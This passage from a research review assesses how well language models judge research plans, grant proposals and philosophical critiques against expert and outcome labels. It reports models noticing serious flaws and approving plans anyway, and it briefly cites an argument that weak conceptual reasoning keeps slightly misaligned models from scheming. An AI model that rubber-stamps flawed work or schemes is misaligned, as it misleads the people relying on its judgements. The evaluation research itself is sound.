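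A rule that sorts plans only by length has a *d*′ of about 0.55, higher than that of two of the 12 models under the standard prompt.

### What experts could see in the same plans

The ICLR reviewers had read whole papers, including the results, so some of the flaws they found may not have been visible in the plans given to the models. Ho and colleagues therefore had experts judge 327 of the plans without seeing the papers. Against the experts' labels, the models' average false-positive rate under the standard prompt was 64.8%, almost the same as the 65.3% against the conference labels for the same plans.

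The published rates also imply that the experts' labels match the conference's on 260 of the 327 plans, or 80%. The experts rejected 191 of the 208 plans that count as unsound under the conference labels. So people could see from the text alone that most of these plans were weak, and missing information doesn't explain why the models approved about two thirds of them.

The experts were strict and also rejected 50 of the 119 plans that were sound according to the conference labels. If those labels are treated as correct, the experts have a *d*′ of about 1.6, compared with about 1.3 for Opus 4.6 and 0.58 for the models' average rates on the same plans. This comparison is rough and may overstate the experts' advantage, because the 327 plans are the ones Ho and colleagues retained after relabelling. They warn against treating the expert judgements as a ceiling on human performance, and the gap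 between the experts and Opus 4.6 could easily be due to chance.

Under the standard prompt, the models look more discerning with the expert labels (pooled *d*′ = 0.97) than with the conference labels (0.58), presumably because the experts based their verdicts on the same text the models read. Under the severe prompt, *d*′ again falls, to 0.58 with the expert labels.

Models may have rejected so many plans under the severe prompt because it told them to reject a plan if its information was "incomplete or ambiguous". These plans are summaries of longer papers, so a model that takes the instruction literally can find something missing in almost any of them. Leniency by the reviewers who accepted the papers probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the models rejected 61% of the plans whose papers the conference singled out for a talk or similar distinction, compared with 64% of all the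 sound plans.

Results on topics close to alignment were mixed. On average, models approved 78% of the unsound plans for papers that ICLR classed under alignment, safety and security, compared with 74% across all areas and 64% for interpretability. Memory of the published papers doesn't seem to explain this leniency, since models that were trained before the 2026 submissions appeared still approved 77% of that year's unsound plans.

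### Noticing a flaw and approving the plan anyway

Ho and colleagues print several of the models' explanations, and in some of them the model finds a serious problem but doesn't act on it.

One plan would train a speech model on both sound and video and then run it on sound alone. The hypothesis is that this model will beat one trained only on sound while needing less computation than one that uses both. The planned measures cover speech quality and recognition errors, but not computing time, memory or anything else that would test the claim about computation. GPT-5.4 called this omission important but approved the plan. Opus 4.6 also noticed it but suggested that the missing measurements "may be implicitly covered". Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned no weaknesses.

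Another plan claims that a small language model can handle many tasks without extra training for each one. It compares this model with much larger ones that receive no task-specific training. But the small model's training data includes examples from the test tasks, so beating the larger models wouldn't show that it can handle tasks without such training. GPT-5.4 raised concerns about fairness but again approved the plan.

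Ho and colleagues suggest that models give too much weight to familiar benchmarks and comparisons, and too little to faults they have already found. GPT-5.4's verdict on a *sound* plan, which adds privacy protection to a method for steering a model's behaviour, fits this. GPT-5.4 called the plan's missing privacy details a "significant concern" but approved it, describing its flaws as moderate rather than fundamental. It found no obvious fundamental flaws in the speech plan either. If a judge makes similar complaints about good and bad plans, those complaints can't help it much in deciding between them. However, these are only a few examples that the researchers chose.

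The leniency doesn't seem to come mainly from the training that makes chatbots agreeable. Ho and colleagues compared a Qwen3.5 model before and after it was trained to follow instructions, and each version approved 81% of the unsound plans.

### Searching the literature

A model that lacks background knowledge might judge better if it could look things up. In *ScholarEval*, Moussa, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) built a system that lists the methods in a research idea, searches for papers that used similar ones, and summarises the evidence for and against each. On 117 ideas from four sciences, it covered more of the expert reviewers' points than OpenAI's Deep Research, a general search agent. Scientists who tried both found the new system more useful.

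It was not good at screening out unsound plans. Ho and colleagues had it mark each method from 0 to 10 and averaged the marks. With a pass mark of 5 or 6, it approved every plan, and with 7 it rejected fewer than 3% of the unsound ones. On the 350 plans for which it found literature on every method, a pass mark of 8 passed 73% of the sound plans and 66% of the unsound ones.

Ho and colleagues count this as a modest improvement over direct prompting because the errors are better balanced. However, the search system's *d*′ at that pass mark is only about 0.2, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for direct prompting on the same 350 plans. Only 103 of those plans are unsound, so the search system may not actually be worse, but there is no evidence here that searching helped it tell sound plans from unsound ones.

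The system's definition of soundness may be part of the reason. Moussa and colleagues define it as whether similar uses of a method have succeeded in published work. But every method in a plan can have a good record while the experiment as a whole fails to test the claim. The speech plan, for example, uses standard datasets and metrics, but none of them measures computing cost.

### Which planted flaws models catch

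Planting a known flaw in a sound plan establishes which flaw a judge should find, which conference labels don't do. Ho and colleagues took 100 sound plans and replaced the datasets and measures with ones from a different field, leaving the hypothesis unchanged. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of the originals and 1% of the altered versions, so it does compare the hypothesis with the experiment. But such an obvious mismatch is rare in real proposals, and GPT-5.4 still approved 35% of the plans with natural flaws. Ho and colleagues tried no other model and no subtler alteration, such as removing a control.

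Subtler flaws in complete papers are harder to detect. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) describes a test in which researchers edited high-quality papers to break the logic of the research, then compared automatic reviews of the original and edited versions. The reviews should have become more critical after the edits, but the automatic reviewers failed to detect the faulty reasoning.

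The most detailed test of whether models notice planted defects uses research funding applications. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) took six real computer-science applications to a British funding council and made 42 damaged versions of each, with one defect per version. A small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, reviewed every version. Three other models then judged whether each review had criticised the planted defect or an obvious consequence of it.

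The reviews caught 21.2% of the defects overall. The table shows how often the model fully identified each kind of defect when it read the whole application at once and when it reviewed one group of sections at a time. The percentages are calculated from the counts that Thorne and colleagues report.

| Defect | Example | Whole application | By section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor fit with the funding call | The call now asks for something else | 35% | 53% |
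| Funding | An inflated budget | 26% | 36% |
| Timeline | Too much work in too little time | 21% | 27% |
| Team | No evidence of a needed skill | 7% | 11% |
| Impact | Irrelevant partners | 4% | 30% |
| Clarity | Vague methods, unexplained acronyms | 1% | 15% |

The model did best where it could check the application against something explicit, such as the funder's requirements or a table of costs. The clarity defects matter most for this report, because some of them make specific text vague. One type of edit changes "1,250 participants across 15 different countries" to "many participants across several countries". Another deletes the technique from a sentence about building a framework to detect anomalies in real time. The edited sentence names a goal but not how the team would reach it, much like the "robust reasoning transparency" proposal earlier.

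This is the closest to a direct test of whether a model notices missing substance, and the model almost always failed. But the clarity group also includes trivial edits, such as deleting phrases that link sentences, and the results don't separate these from edits that removed content. A reviewer might also notice a small defect and reasonably not mention it. Thorne and colleagues had no human reviewers look for the same defects, so it isn't clear how many a person would have mentioned.

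They suggest that models infer what an unclear passage must mean instead of flagging it. Opus 4.6 may have done something similar when it assumed that the speech plan implicitly covered the missing measurements. Filling gaps is useful when a model is helping a writer, but a model that does it when judging will give a vague plan credit for details it lacks.

Asking for more scepticism didn't help with grant applications either. Thorne and colleagues built a council of five simulated reviewers, including a "methodological sceptic", who ranked one another's reviews before a simulated chair combined them. At medium reasoning effort, the council detected no more than a single reading did and used about eight times as many tokens. Reviewing the application section by section worked better and made scores more repeatable. About half of the variation in the section-by-section scores reflected real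 differences between versions of the application, compared with 14% for a single reading.

GPT-OSS-20B is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and all six applications came from one university. The percentages are therefore less likely than the order of the results to hold for other models.

### Making authors name the refuting result

If judges overlook what an author leaves out, a form with a box for each commitment might help. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, published such a form with a benchmark called Lit2Test. Every proposal must fill in six fields:

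- **literature gap**, a disagreement or unanswered question in a given set of papers
- **hypothesis**, a claim with its conditions, mechanism and expected difference
- **minimal test**, the smallest experiment that could decide the question
- **decisive metric**, the one measurement that would settle it
- **supporting result**, what the author would see if the hypothesis were true
- **falsifying result**, what would make the author reject it

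Filling in the last two fields means making the advance commitment that falsifiability requires. A judge can check both fields against the metric to see whether the same number would appear in each.

Wang and colleagues assembled 200 groups of four related machine-learning papers and had four models each write one proposal per group. Pairing the proposals within each group gave 1,200 comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and picked the same winner both times in 950 comparisons. In the other 250 (21%), it picked different winners or called at least one tie.

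Tests with planted defects suggest that the judge responds to the content of the fields. When Wang and colleagues put an obvious defect into one field, Gemini preferred the intact version in all 40 comparisons for each of the three fields they tested. Subtle defects produced a smaller but clear preference, strongest for the decisive metric, while harmless rewording always led to a tie. Yet the same model approved 74% of SoundnessBench's unsound plans. Comparing two nearly identical versions is much easier than reviewing a single proposal with no intact copy, because the difference between the versions points to the flaw.

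The falsifying result did little to help the judge tell ordinary proposals apart. In a closer analysis of 180 judgements, the judge saw a difference in falsifiability in only 33, and that difference alone decided only one. The judge mostly distinguished proposals by whether the test was small and feasible and whether the metric suited the hypothesis. Wang and colleagues call falsifiability an "admissibility floor" that all four models had met. That seems right, but it also means that a model can easily write an acceptable falsifying result when a form asks for one, so having one is weak evidence that the author has thought about what could go wrong.

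The format makes proposals easier to audit, but the study doesn't show that it makes judging more reliable. Wang and colleagues say the falsifying field helps with auditing but doesn't improve the proposals, and the judge didn't systematically prefer versions that included it. Presenting the same content as ordinary prose didn't by itself change the verdicts either.

The ranking of the four models came out the same in all 10,000 random resamplings of the data, and a second judge model produced the same ranking. But hundreds of noisy comparisons can rank four models reliably even if many of the individual verdicts are wrong, and someone choosing between two proposals has only one verdict to go on. Three computer-science undergraduates who judged a sample with the same six fields agreed with each other only slightly more than chance (0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).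 In the 39 cases where most of them picked the same winner and Gemini's verdict did not depend on presentation order, the majority agreed with Gemini 34 times.

To test whether the form helps, someone would have to give judges many ideas, each with and without the six fields. Comparing the two versions would show whether the form affects how often verdicts change with the order and how often they match experienced researchers' verdicts.

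## How well models judge conceptual arguments

Some alignment proposals depend on claims that no practical experiment could settle, such as the claim that honesty trained into today's models would survive in a far more capable system. A judge that checks only the proposed experiment would miss a bad argument for running it.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a question as *conceptual* if people can't look up the answer and have no agreed method for finding it, but can still make progress by debating it. Most of philosophy fits this definition, and many questions in AI safety fit it in part. For example, whether a formal definition captures what people mean by "deception" is a conceptual question, but what follows from that definition is a mathematical one.

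### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

A judge model's verdicts on such questions are hard to check when the answers are unknown. Cooper and colleagues propose checking its ratings of arguments instead, because they think people can agree more easily about arguments than about conclusions.

Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that the right action is whichever does the most good overall. Bob objects that the theory fails when the amount of good is infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that Bob's objection is solid, that it concerns a side issue, and that it is nearly irrelevant if Alice limited her claim to finite cases. Cooper and colleagues infer that arguments are easiest to rate in context, and sometimes easier to rate on one quality at a time.

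They also say that rating arguments helps people reach conclusions, but they support this only by noting that people normally reach philosophical conclusions by weighing arguments. Accurate ratings of ten objections to a proposal would be useful, but somebody would still have to decide what the objections together imply about the proposal.

### The dataset

The version of their Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset that they released in July 2026 contains 951 critiques of 442 short *position texts* on subjects such as AI safety, decision theory, ethics and politics. Most of the positions come from books, blogs, magazines and forums. Language models wrote 478 of the critiques, and the team deliberately included some on which the best judge models disagreed. Experts typically spent 5 to 15 minutes on a short critique and rated it from 0 to 1 on seven scales.

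| Scale | What the rater decides |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critic refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critic wrote is true |
| Clarity | Whether a reader who makes an effort can pin down the meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the argument |
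| Single issue | Whether the critic keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

Strength and centrality matter mainly as a product, which estimates how much of the position the critic has refuted. Suppose an author argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and that either would lead to Z, so Z has a 75% chance. Disproving X would cut the chance of Z to 50%, a reduction of one third, so the centrality of X is 1/3. A critique that only halved the chance of X would have a strength of 1/2. The product is 1/6, which matches the one-sixth fall in the chance of Z, from 75% to 62.5%.

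Multiplying centrality by strength also removes an ambiguity about which claim a critique targets. Suppose a critic argues that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is a bad system because it fails an important criterion. It does fail the criterion, but the criterion hardly matters. One rater might take the target to be approval voting itself and give a centrality of 1 and a strength of 0.1. Another might take the target to be the claim that approval voting meets the criterion, and give a centrality of 0.1 and a strength of 1. Both have understood the critique, and both products are 0.1. Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity so common that they stopped trying to resolve disagreements about the two scales separately.

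### Where a model went wrong

Many philosophers hold that purely factual premises can't establish a moral conclusion, or that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". One position text offers a counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline.

A critic replies that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise is only a claim about what somebody believes. It could be true even if nobody had any moral obligations.

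A better critique of the same text is that the second premise contains a hidden "ought". The argument works only if that premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim. The experts gave this critique scores of 0.95, 1 and 1.

Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique 0.9. Its reasoning began by summarising the argument correctly and giving the critique a centrality of 1, as the experts had, because the counterexample would fail if its first premise made a moral claim.

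Opus 4 made its mistake when rating the critique's strength. The critique fails because the premise describes a belief. Opus 4 noted that this makes the premise "grammatically descriptive", but then wrote that the premise "smuggles in normative content" through what the belief is about. This confuses reporting a moral claim with making one. Opus 4 called the supposed error a well-known fallacy and rated the critique 0.9 for strength. It repeated the mistake in its other ratings, giving 1 for correctness and 0.9 overall.

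This was one of Opus 4's largest mistakes on the dataset, but Cooper and colleagues describe this kind of mistake as fairly typical, because the model reached a wrong conclusion with little reasoning. Showing models some rated examples first made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some of these failures. The mistake also resembles GPT-5.4's approval of the unsound speech plan even though it had identified the decisive fact.

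### Two ways of counting errors

The first measure, the ranking loss, depends only on which of two critiques of the same position a judge ranks higher. Emery Cooper, the main rater, gave the two critiques above overall ratings of 0 and 1. A judge's loss is 0 for ranking them correctly, 0.5 for tying them, and 1, the full difference between the ratings, for reversing them. Reversing two critiques that Cooper had rated 0.45 and 0.43 would give a loss of only 0.02, since such a small difference may be noise. The measure averages the losses within each position and then across positions.

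On 856 such pairs, GPT-5 had the lowest loss of the 2025 models, at 0.080, followed by o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a loss of 0.146. Ranking at random gave a loss of 0.173, and the weakest models did no better.

These losses are easier to interpret as accuracy. A random judge loses half the average difference within a pair, so that average must be about 0.35. GPT-5 lost 23% of that, so when pairs are weighted by the size of their difference, it ranked a little over three quarters of them correctly.

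The ranking loss can miss serious errors, however. If Opus 4 had given the good critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument 0.95, it would have lost nothing on that pair, despite rating a worthless critique at 0.9. The second measure catches this by comparing the ratings themselves. Half of it is the error in the overall rating, and a fifth is the error in the product of strength and centrality. Clarity and correctness count for a tenth each, and the last two scales for a twentieth each. (When the human rater found a critique very unclear, only clarity and the overall rating count.) Compared with Cooper's ratings, Opus 4's loss on the bad critique was

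0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73.

Cooper and colleagues used this measure to compare GPT-5 with three other experts, each on the critiques that the expert and Cooper had both rated.

| Expert | Critiques in common | Expert's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

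The experts came closer than GPT-5 to Cooper's ratings in all three comparisons, and the first difference is too large to attribute to chance. GPT-5 may have done worse partly because it misjudged the scale rather than the critiques. The average overall rating is only a little above 0.3, so a judge that expects higher ratings will lose points on nearly every critique. When scored by squared error, only a few frontier models did better than giving every critique the average rating.

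Extra reasoning hardly helped. In ten comparisons of a model with and without trained "thinking", the ranking loss fell in six, rose in three and stayed the same in one, and all the changes were small. The prompt told every model to think step by step, so the comparisons test only the longer reasoning that developers train into models. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers train it mostly on mathematics and code, where software can check the answers, and that the skill doesn't carry over to conceptual arguments. On TASTE a year later, only Fable 5 clearly benefited from more reasoning.

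### Is it true that arguments are easier to rate?

The best evidence comes from 52 critiques that four experts rated separately and then discussed. Two other experts rated some of the critiques. The discussion took seven to eight hours of meetings, plus some writing. Raters were told to change a rating only for reasons related to the argument, not just because others disagreed.

The experts' ratings differed from the final group average by 0.081 to 0.127 before discussion, depending on the expert, and by 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's ratings differed from the same average by 0.169. The comparison slightly favors the experts because each expert's own ratings are part of the average, but excluding those ratings would raise the experts' post-discussion figures by no more than about a third.

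Discussion may not account for all of the improvement. Cooper rechecked most of her ratings before seeing anyone else's, and her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult judge models' ratings, but thought they added little beyond what she gained from rechecking. This supports the suspicion that rushed reading caused some of the disagreement in TASTE.

Three large disagreements remained. One was about how to interpret a text, and another was about whether a position's author would already have taken the objection into account. The third was about a critique of the claim that only interference by others can make people unfree, so poverty doesn't. The critic compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removed them at birth, and finds it odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Cooper rated this critique 0.35 and the others rated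 it 0.70 to 0.78, mostly because they disagreed about how compelling the comparison was.

This evidence supports the thesis fairly well. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critic's conclusion was true still largely agreed on the strength of the critique. Differences in interpretation caused much more disagreement than differences in philosophical outlook. But the raters never scored conclusions the way they scored arguments, so nobody measured how much easier arguments are to judge than conclusions. The raters were also a handful of collaborators using the project's own rubric, so they probably agreed more than strangers would.

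Some arguments also can't be judged separately from a disputed conclusion. One position text claims that choosing an embryo that will grow into a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critic relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it leaves some particular person worse off. Many people find this view appealing, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it, and a rater who takes those into account will find the critique much weaker. A judge of alignment proposals would face the same difficulty with an argument that assumes or denies a sharp left turn.

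### Giving vague critics too much credit

LMCA's raters found that a vague critique sometimes pointed towards a good objection they already knew. They then had to decide whether the critic had made the objection or they were supplying it themselves. Cooper and colleagues report that this happened particularly often with critiques by language models, which occasionally made a correct point "by accident" and then wrote something that showed they hadn't understood it.

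An expert may be more prone to this error than a novice, because the expert can think of more good objections to read into the text. The same could easily happen with proposals. A researcher who sees "causal analysis" in the "robust reasoning transparency" framework may think of a specific experiment and credit the author with it.

The rubric instructs raters to read fairly literally, which is meant to prevent this. A critic who writes only that an author "does not justify its claims" should generally get zero for strength. Complaining that a position doesn't engage with the "nuanced complexities" of an issue counts as dead weight unless the critic names the complexities. These rules come close to a definition of vacuity and could easily be adapted for proposals.

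But it's hard to tell from the published scores whether models can apply them. Clarity and dead weight make up only 15% of the second measure for most critiques. If half of a critique was filler and a judge rated it as having no dead weight, the judge would lose only 0.025. Cooper and colleagues admit that even their human ratings don't reliably show when a critique is "clearly not satisfactory".

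Under another LMCA rule, raters should judge a critique of an ambiguous position mainly on the plausible reading where the critic does worst. That is fair in a debate, but if the method were used to screen proposals, it would reward vagueness, because an author who hasn't committed to anything can escape most objections. An empty proposal might therefore survive every critique, just as a good one might. LMCA mostly avoids this problem because it tries to exclude very unclear positions.

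### One main rater and some telltale styles

Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the model ranking above measures agreement with her ratings alone. The other experts' ratings were fairly close to hers, so this is less worrying than it would be for TASTE, but a model could still score higher by learning her particular standards. She also rechecked the ratings where she differed most from the strongest judge models, which probably corrected some mistakes but would not have revealed any that she and the models shared.

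Style is a bigger concern because it can reveal who wrote a critique. The critiques by language models are disproportionately weak and the long ones that the team wrote are almost always strong, so Cooper and colleagues suspect that a judge could score well "in meaningless ways", by recognising the author. The ranking loss doesn't rule this out, because critiques of the same position can have different kinds of author. The human raters didn't see the source either, but they could often guess when a model had written the text.

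Outsiders can't easily check how much this matters because, as the research group Epoch AI notes, the dataset isn't public, although researchers can request access. Keeping the dataset private does make it less likely that models have seen the ratings in training.

### The newer scores

By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. It is now the main part of an index that Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, built from three benchmarks:

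- **LMCA** (60% of the index) measures how closely a model's overall ratings follow the experts'. The score is the correlation between them, multiplied by 100.
- **ACCoRD** (20%) checks whether a model's answers to conceptual questions are consistent with each other. For example, a model should never give "A and B" a higher probability than A. The index uses 567 such constraints that the researchers checked by hand.
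- **DTBench** (20%) has 407 multiple-choice questions about situations in which an agent's choice is evidence of what similar agents, such as copies of itself, will do. These have correct answers, and Epoch AI gives the score for random guessing as 40%.

A model that guessed at random would score 0 on the index. Because expert ratings are noisy, the best achievable LMCA score is probably about 85, so the highest achievable index score is probably about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). On August 10, 2026, the leading model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 ± 2.1.

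These figures aren't comparable with the losses from 2025. They also combine different skills, one of which models have nearly mastered. Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly. Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA, because it couldn't otherwise have reached its total, even with perfect scores on the other two benchmarks. Its ratings therefore follow the experts' at least moderately well, but the top LMCA score was still well below 85.

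Index scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will start to reach its ceiling around August 2027. The August figures predate Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, which may well do better.

Models have improved steadily, but a single rating is still unreliable. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a follow-up project, notes that a stable rating requires averaging several runs of a model on the same critique, which makes good ratings expensive.

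The index is meant to help developers improve this kind of reasoning early, so that models can contribute more to safety research. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) argues against this, claiming that weakness at conceptual reasoning is a large part of what stops today's slightly misaligned models from scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate). If that is right, a low score may also mean that a model is less likely to scheme.

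Opus 5 leads this index but matched only 51% of TASTE's labels. TASTE is small and noisy, so the real gap may be smaller, but the tasks also differ a lot. An LMCA judge gets a detailed rubric and a written objection, while a judge of proposals usually has to think of the objection first. Cooper and colleagues also have a way to test whether models can come up with objections. One model writes a new critique, and another rates it after seeing expert ratings of existing critiques of the same position. This test is not yet part of the index.

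## Judging proposals by what happened afterwards

Most of the gold labels so far have been the opinions of experts who read a proposal, a plan or an argument. The alternative is to take an idea whose outcome is known, hide that outcome, and ask the judge to predict it. Researchers have used four kinds of outcome: how often others cited the work, which journal accepted it, how the experiments turned out, and what the field went on to study. Only experimental results depend much less on opinion, because the other three record what researchers chose to cite, accept or work on.

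None of the four is suited to labelling a proposal as vacuous, because an idea has an outcome only if somebody carries it out. When Si and colleagues paid researchers to carry out other people's ideas, one participant found the assigned idea so vague that carrying it out would have required inventing the method. The team stopped that project and left it out of the results. That was reasonable, since they wanted to test the original ideas, but it means the idea closest to being vacuous never received a score.

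### Citations

The number of later papers that cite a work roughly tracks how useful or interesting other researchers found it. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used citations to build about 720,000 labelled pairs from 2.1 million papers. Each pair matches two papers from the same field and period, one with far more citations than the other. The judge reads both titles and abstracts and predicts which paper has more citations.

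They trained their judge by reinforcement learning. The model attempts the same pair several times, each time writing out its reasoning and then picking a paper. An attempt earns a reward *r* of 1 if the pick is right and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes the attempt more or less likely according to

(*r* − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. These values depend only on which attempts are right, so nobody has to tell the model what good reasoning looks like.

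A prediction counted as correct only if the judge picked the right paper in both orders of presentation. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% without this training, and with 1,000 test pairs the 1.1-point difference could easily be luck. The trained judge also scored 83.1% on papers published after its training data ended, and 88.5% at predicting which of two conference submissions had higher review scores. Training still helped when Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same academic, so the judge wasn't just recognising famous people's work.

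These figures probably overstate how well the judge would do with proposals, because abstracts usually report results. In an informal test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 read short descriptions of the approaches in 38 papers about reinforcement learning for language models, with the results left out. They then tried to rank the papers by how quickly they had gathered citations. All three did about equally badly, and longer descriptions hardly helped. The two tests aren't directly comparable, since the 38 papers were on one topic and all had at least 20 citations, which makes them harder to tell apart.

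Citations also follow fashion, and some important papers are not widely cited for years. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the judge correctly favours a paper on a training algorithm over one on synthetic data, partly on the grounds that algorithms will stay relevant for longer. This is a sensible way to predict popularity, but it has little to do with whether either idea was sound.

Researchers could already build the same test for alignment, since alignment papers have citations too. But the field is small, so citation counts would largely reflect the interests of the same kind of people who rated proposals for TASTE. If many of them shared a mistaken view of how AI systems go wrong, the papers that spread that view would count as successes.

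### Publication

Journals judge a particular piece of work, and they do so before citations accumulate. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, sorted journals in eight fields into four tiers of prestige. They reduced recent articles to short pitches containing only the research question and its theoretical framing, then asked judges to guess the journal's tier. In management research, they also recruited journal editors and editorial board members for the same task.

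| Judge | Management pitches placed in the right tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Eleven frontier models, average | 31% |
| 48 editors and board members, average | 36% |
| Majority vote of those experts, excluding ties | 42% |
| Four fine-tuned models | 55% to 59% |

The fine-tuned models had learned from about 4,500 earlier pitches labelled with their tiers. The best was a small open model with 4 billion parameters, so the advantage came from the examples rather than general ability.

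The frontier models are probably better at judging than their 31% suggests. Six of the eleven never put a pitch in the bottom tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of pitches in the same tier. This is similar to the leniency on SoundnessBench, where a badly placed threshold hid some ability to tell plans apart. When Gong and colleagues showed models two pitches and asked which came from the better journal, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 77% of the time and GPT-5.2 79%. GPT-4.1 scored 76% before fine-tuning and 84% afterwards, a much smaller gain than on the four-tier task, where it rose from about chance to 55%. Much of what it learned from fine-tuning was therefore probably where the boundaries between tiers lie.

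A journal's prestige is also a poor measure of an idea's quality. Editors accept articles partly for their methods and results, which the judges couldn't see. Gong and colleagues warn that a model trained on such decisions may learn to favor incremental work and whatever approach dominates the field. Standards also change. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 47% on the newest articles and put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier. The same model trained on recent articles scored 58%.

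Alignment has no established hierarchy of journals, and some influential work, including the exchange between Soares and his critics, appears on forums. Decisions at machine-learning conferences could provide labels for experimental alignment papers, as they did for SoundnessBench, but would leave out much of the conceptual work.

### Experimental results

An experiment can show that an idea failed even if everybody liked it. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that a single paper had tested against each other, such as two ways to jailbreak a model. A language model reads a description of each method and predicts which one won on more benchmarks. General-purpose models of the time did no better than guessing. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs and given a search tool to find related papers, predicted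 the winner correctly in 77% of 1,585 pairs.

A judge could often identify the winner by picking the newer method, since researchers usually publish a new method when it beats the old ones. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer method had won. Adding a famous laboratory's name to the losing idea also didn't mislead the judge.

There is less evidence on unpublished ideas, where it would be most useful. The system was right on 21 of 33 pairs involving such ideas, and a guesser would do at least that well about one time in 12. Wen and colleagues also report that it beat human experts "by a large margin", 64.4% to 48.9%. But on the 45 pairs tested, that means the system was right on 29 and the majority vote of five experts on 22, a gap that could well be luck. A later study, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through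 Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), found that small fine-tuned models could match or beat frontier models at a similar task, but it also covered only language processing.

If experts can't predict results, their verdicts on proposals may not mean much. The execution study by Si and colleagues tests this more directly. Researchers spent about 100 hours carrying out each of 43 ideas, 19 written by people and 24 by a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers had scored the ideas from 1 to 10 beforehand, and a new group scored the finished projects without knowing whether a person or the system had written the idea.

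| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell much more than scores for the human ones on every measure. It's less clear whether the model's ideas ended up worse, because with only 43 projects the differences in final scores aren't statistically significant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model now, and newer models' ideas may hold up better.

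The finding about reviewers is more likely to last. Scores given before the work began mostly correlated only weakly with scores given afterwards, and for the model's ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. A judge that perfectly predicted the first group's scores would therefore have been a poor guide to which projects to fund. This counts against using expert preference as a gold label, although the final scores are also opinions, if better informed.

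Judging proposals by experimental outcomes also has a weakness, because someone has to decide what counts as success. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, read recent papers and proposed small follow-up experiments. For each experiment, the model named a measurement and a threshold in advance and estimated the probability of passing it. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments. In one case, four groups of agents proposed the same comparison, and all four results supported the hypothesis. Three groups had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. Scoring these proposals by whether they passed would have penalised the fourth group for making a riskier prediction.

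The models' forecasts were better than assuming the average success rate. Each model also ranked its five experiments by priority, and its first choice was the most valuable one more often than a random pick would be. But Kanke found no evidence that this was better than taking the experiment the model had written down first. Three other model instances judged which experiments were valuable, so this part of the study measures agreement between models rather than an objective outcome.

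Kanke's study also comes close to measuring vacuity after the fact. Reviewers, again models, judged whether the results of each valid experiment supported the hypothesis, counted against it, gave mixed evidence, or left the question open. GPT-6 Luna's experiments were valid as often as those of the larger GPT-6.1 Sol, but only 38% of Luna's valid experiments were informative, compared with 74% of Sol's. Many of Luna's proposals could therefore be carried out as written but yielded little information.

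Some alignment proposals can already be judged by results. Chen and colleagues used benchmarks to score their automated researchers, and the best training methods also helped on a benchmark held back from the agents. We can't yet use benchmarks this way to tell whether a training method would keep a much more capable model honest.

### Why a model can beat experts at experiments

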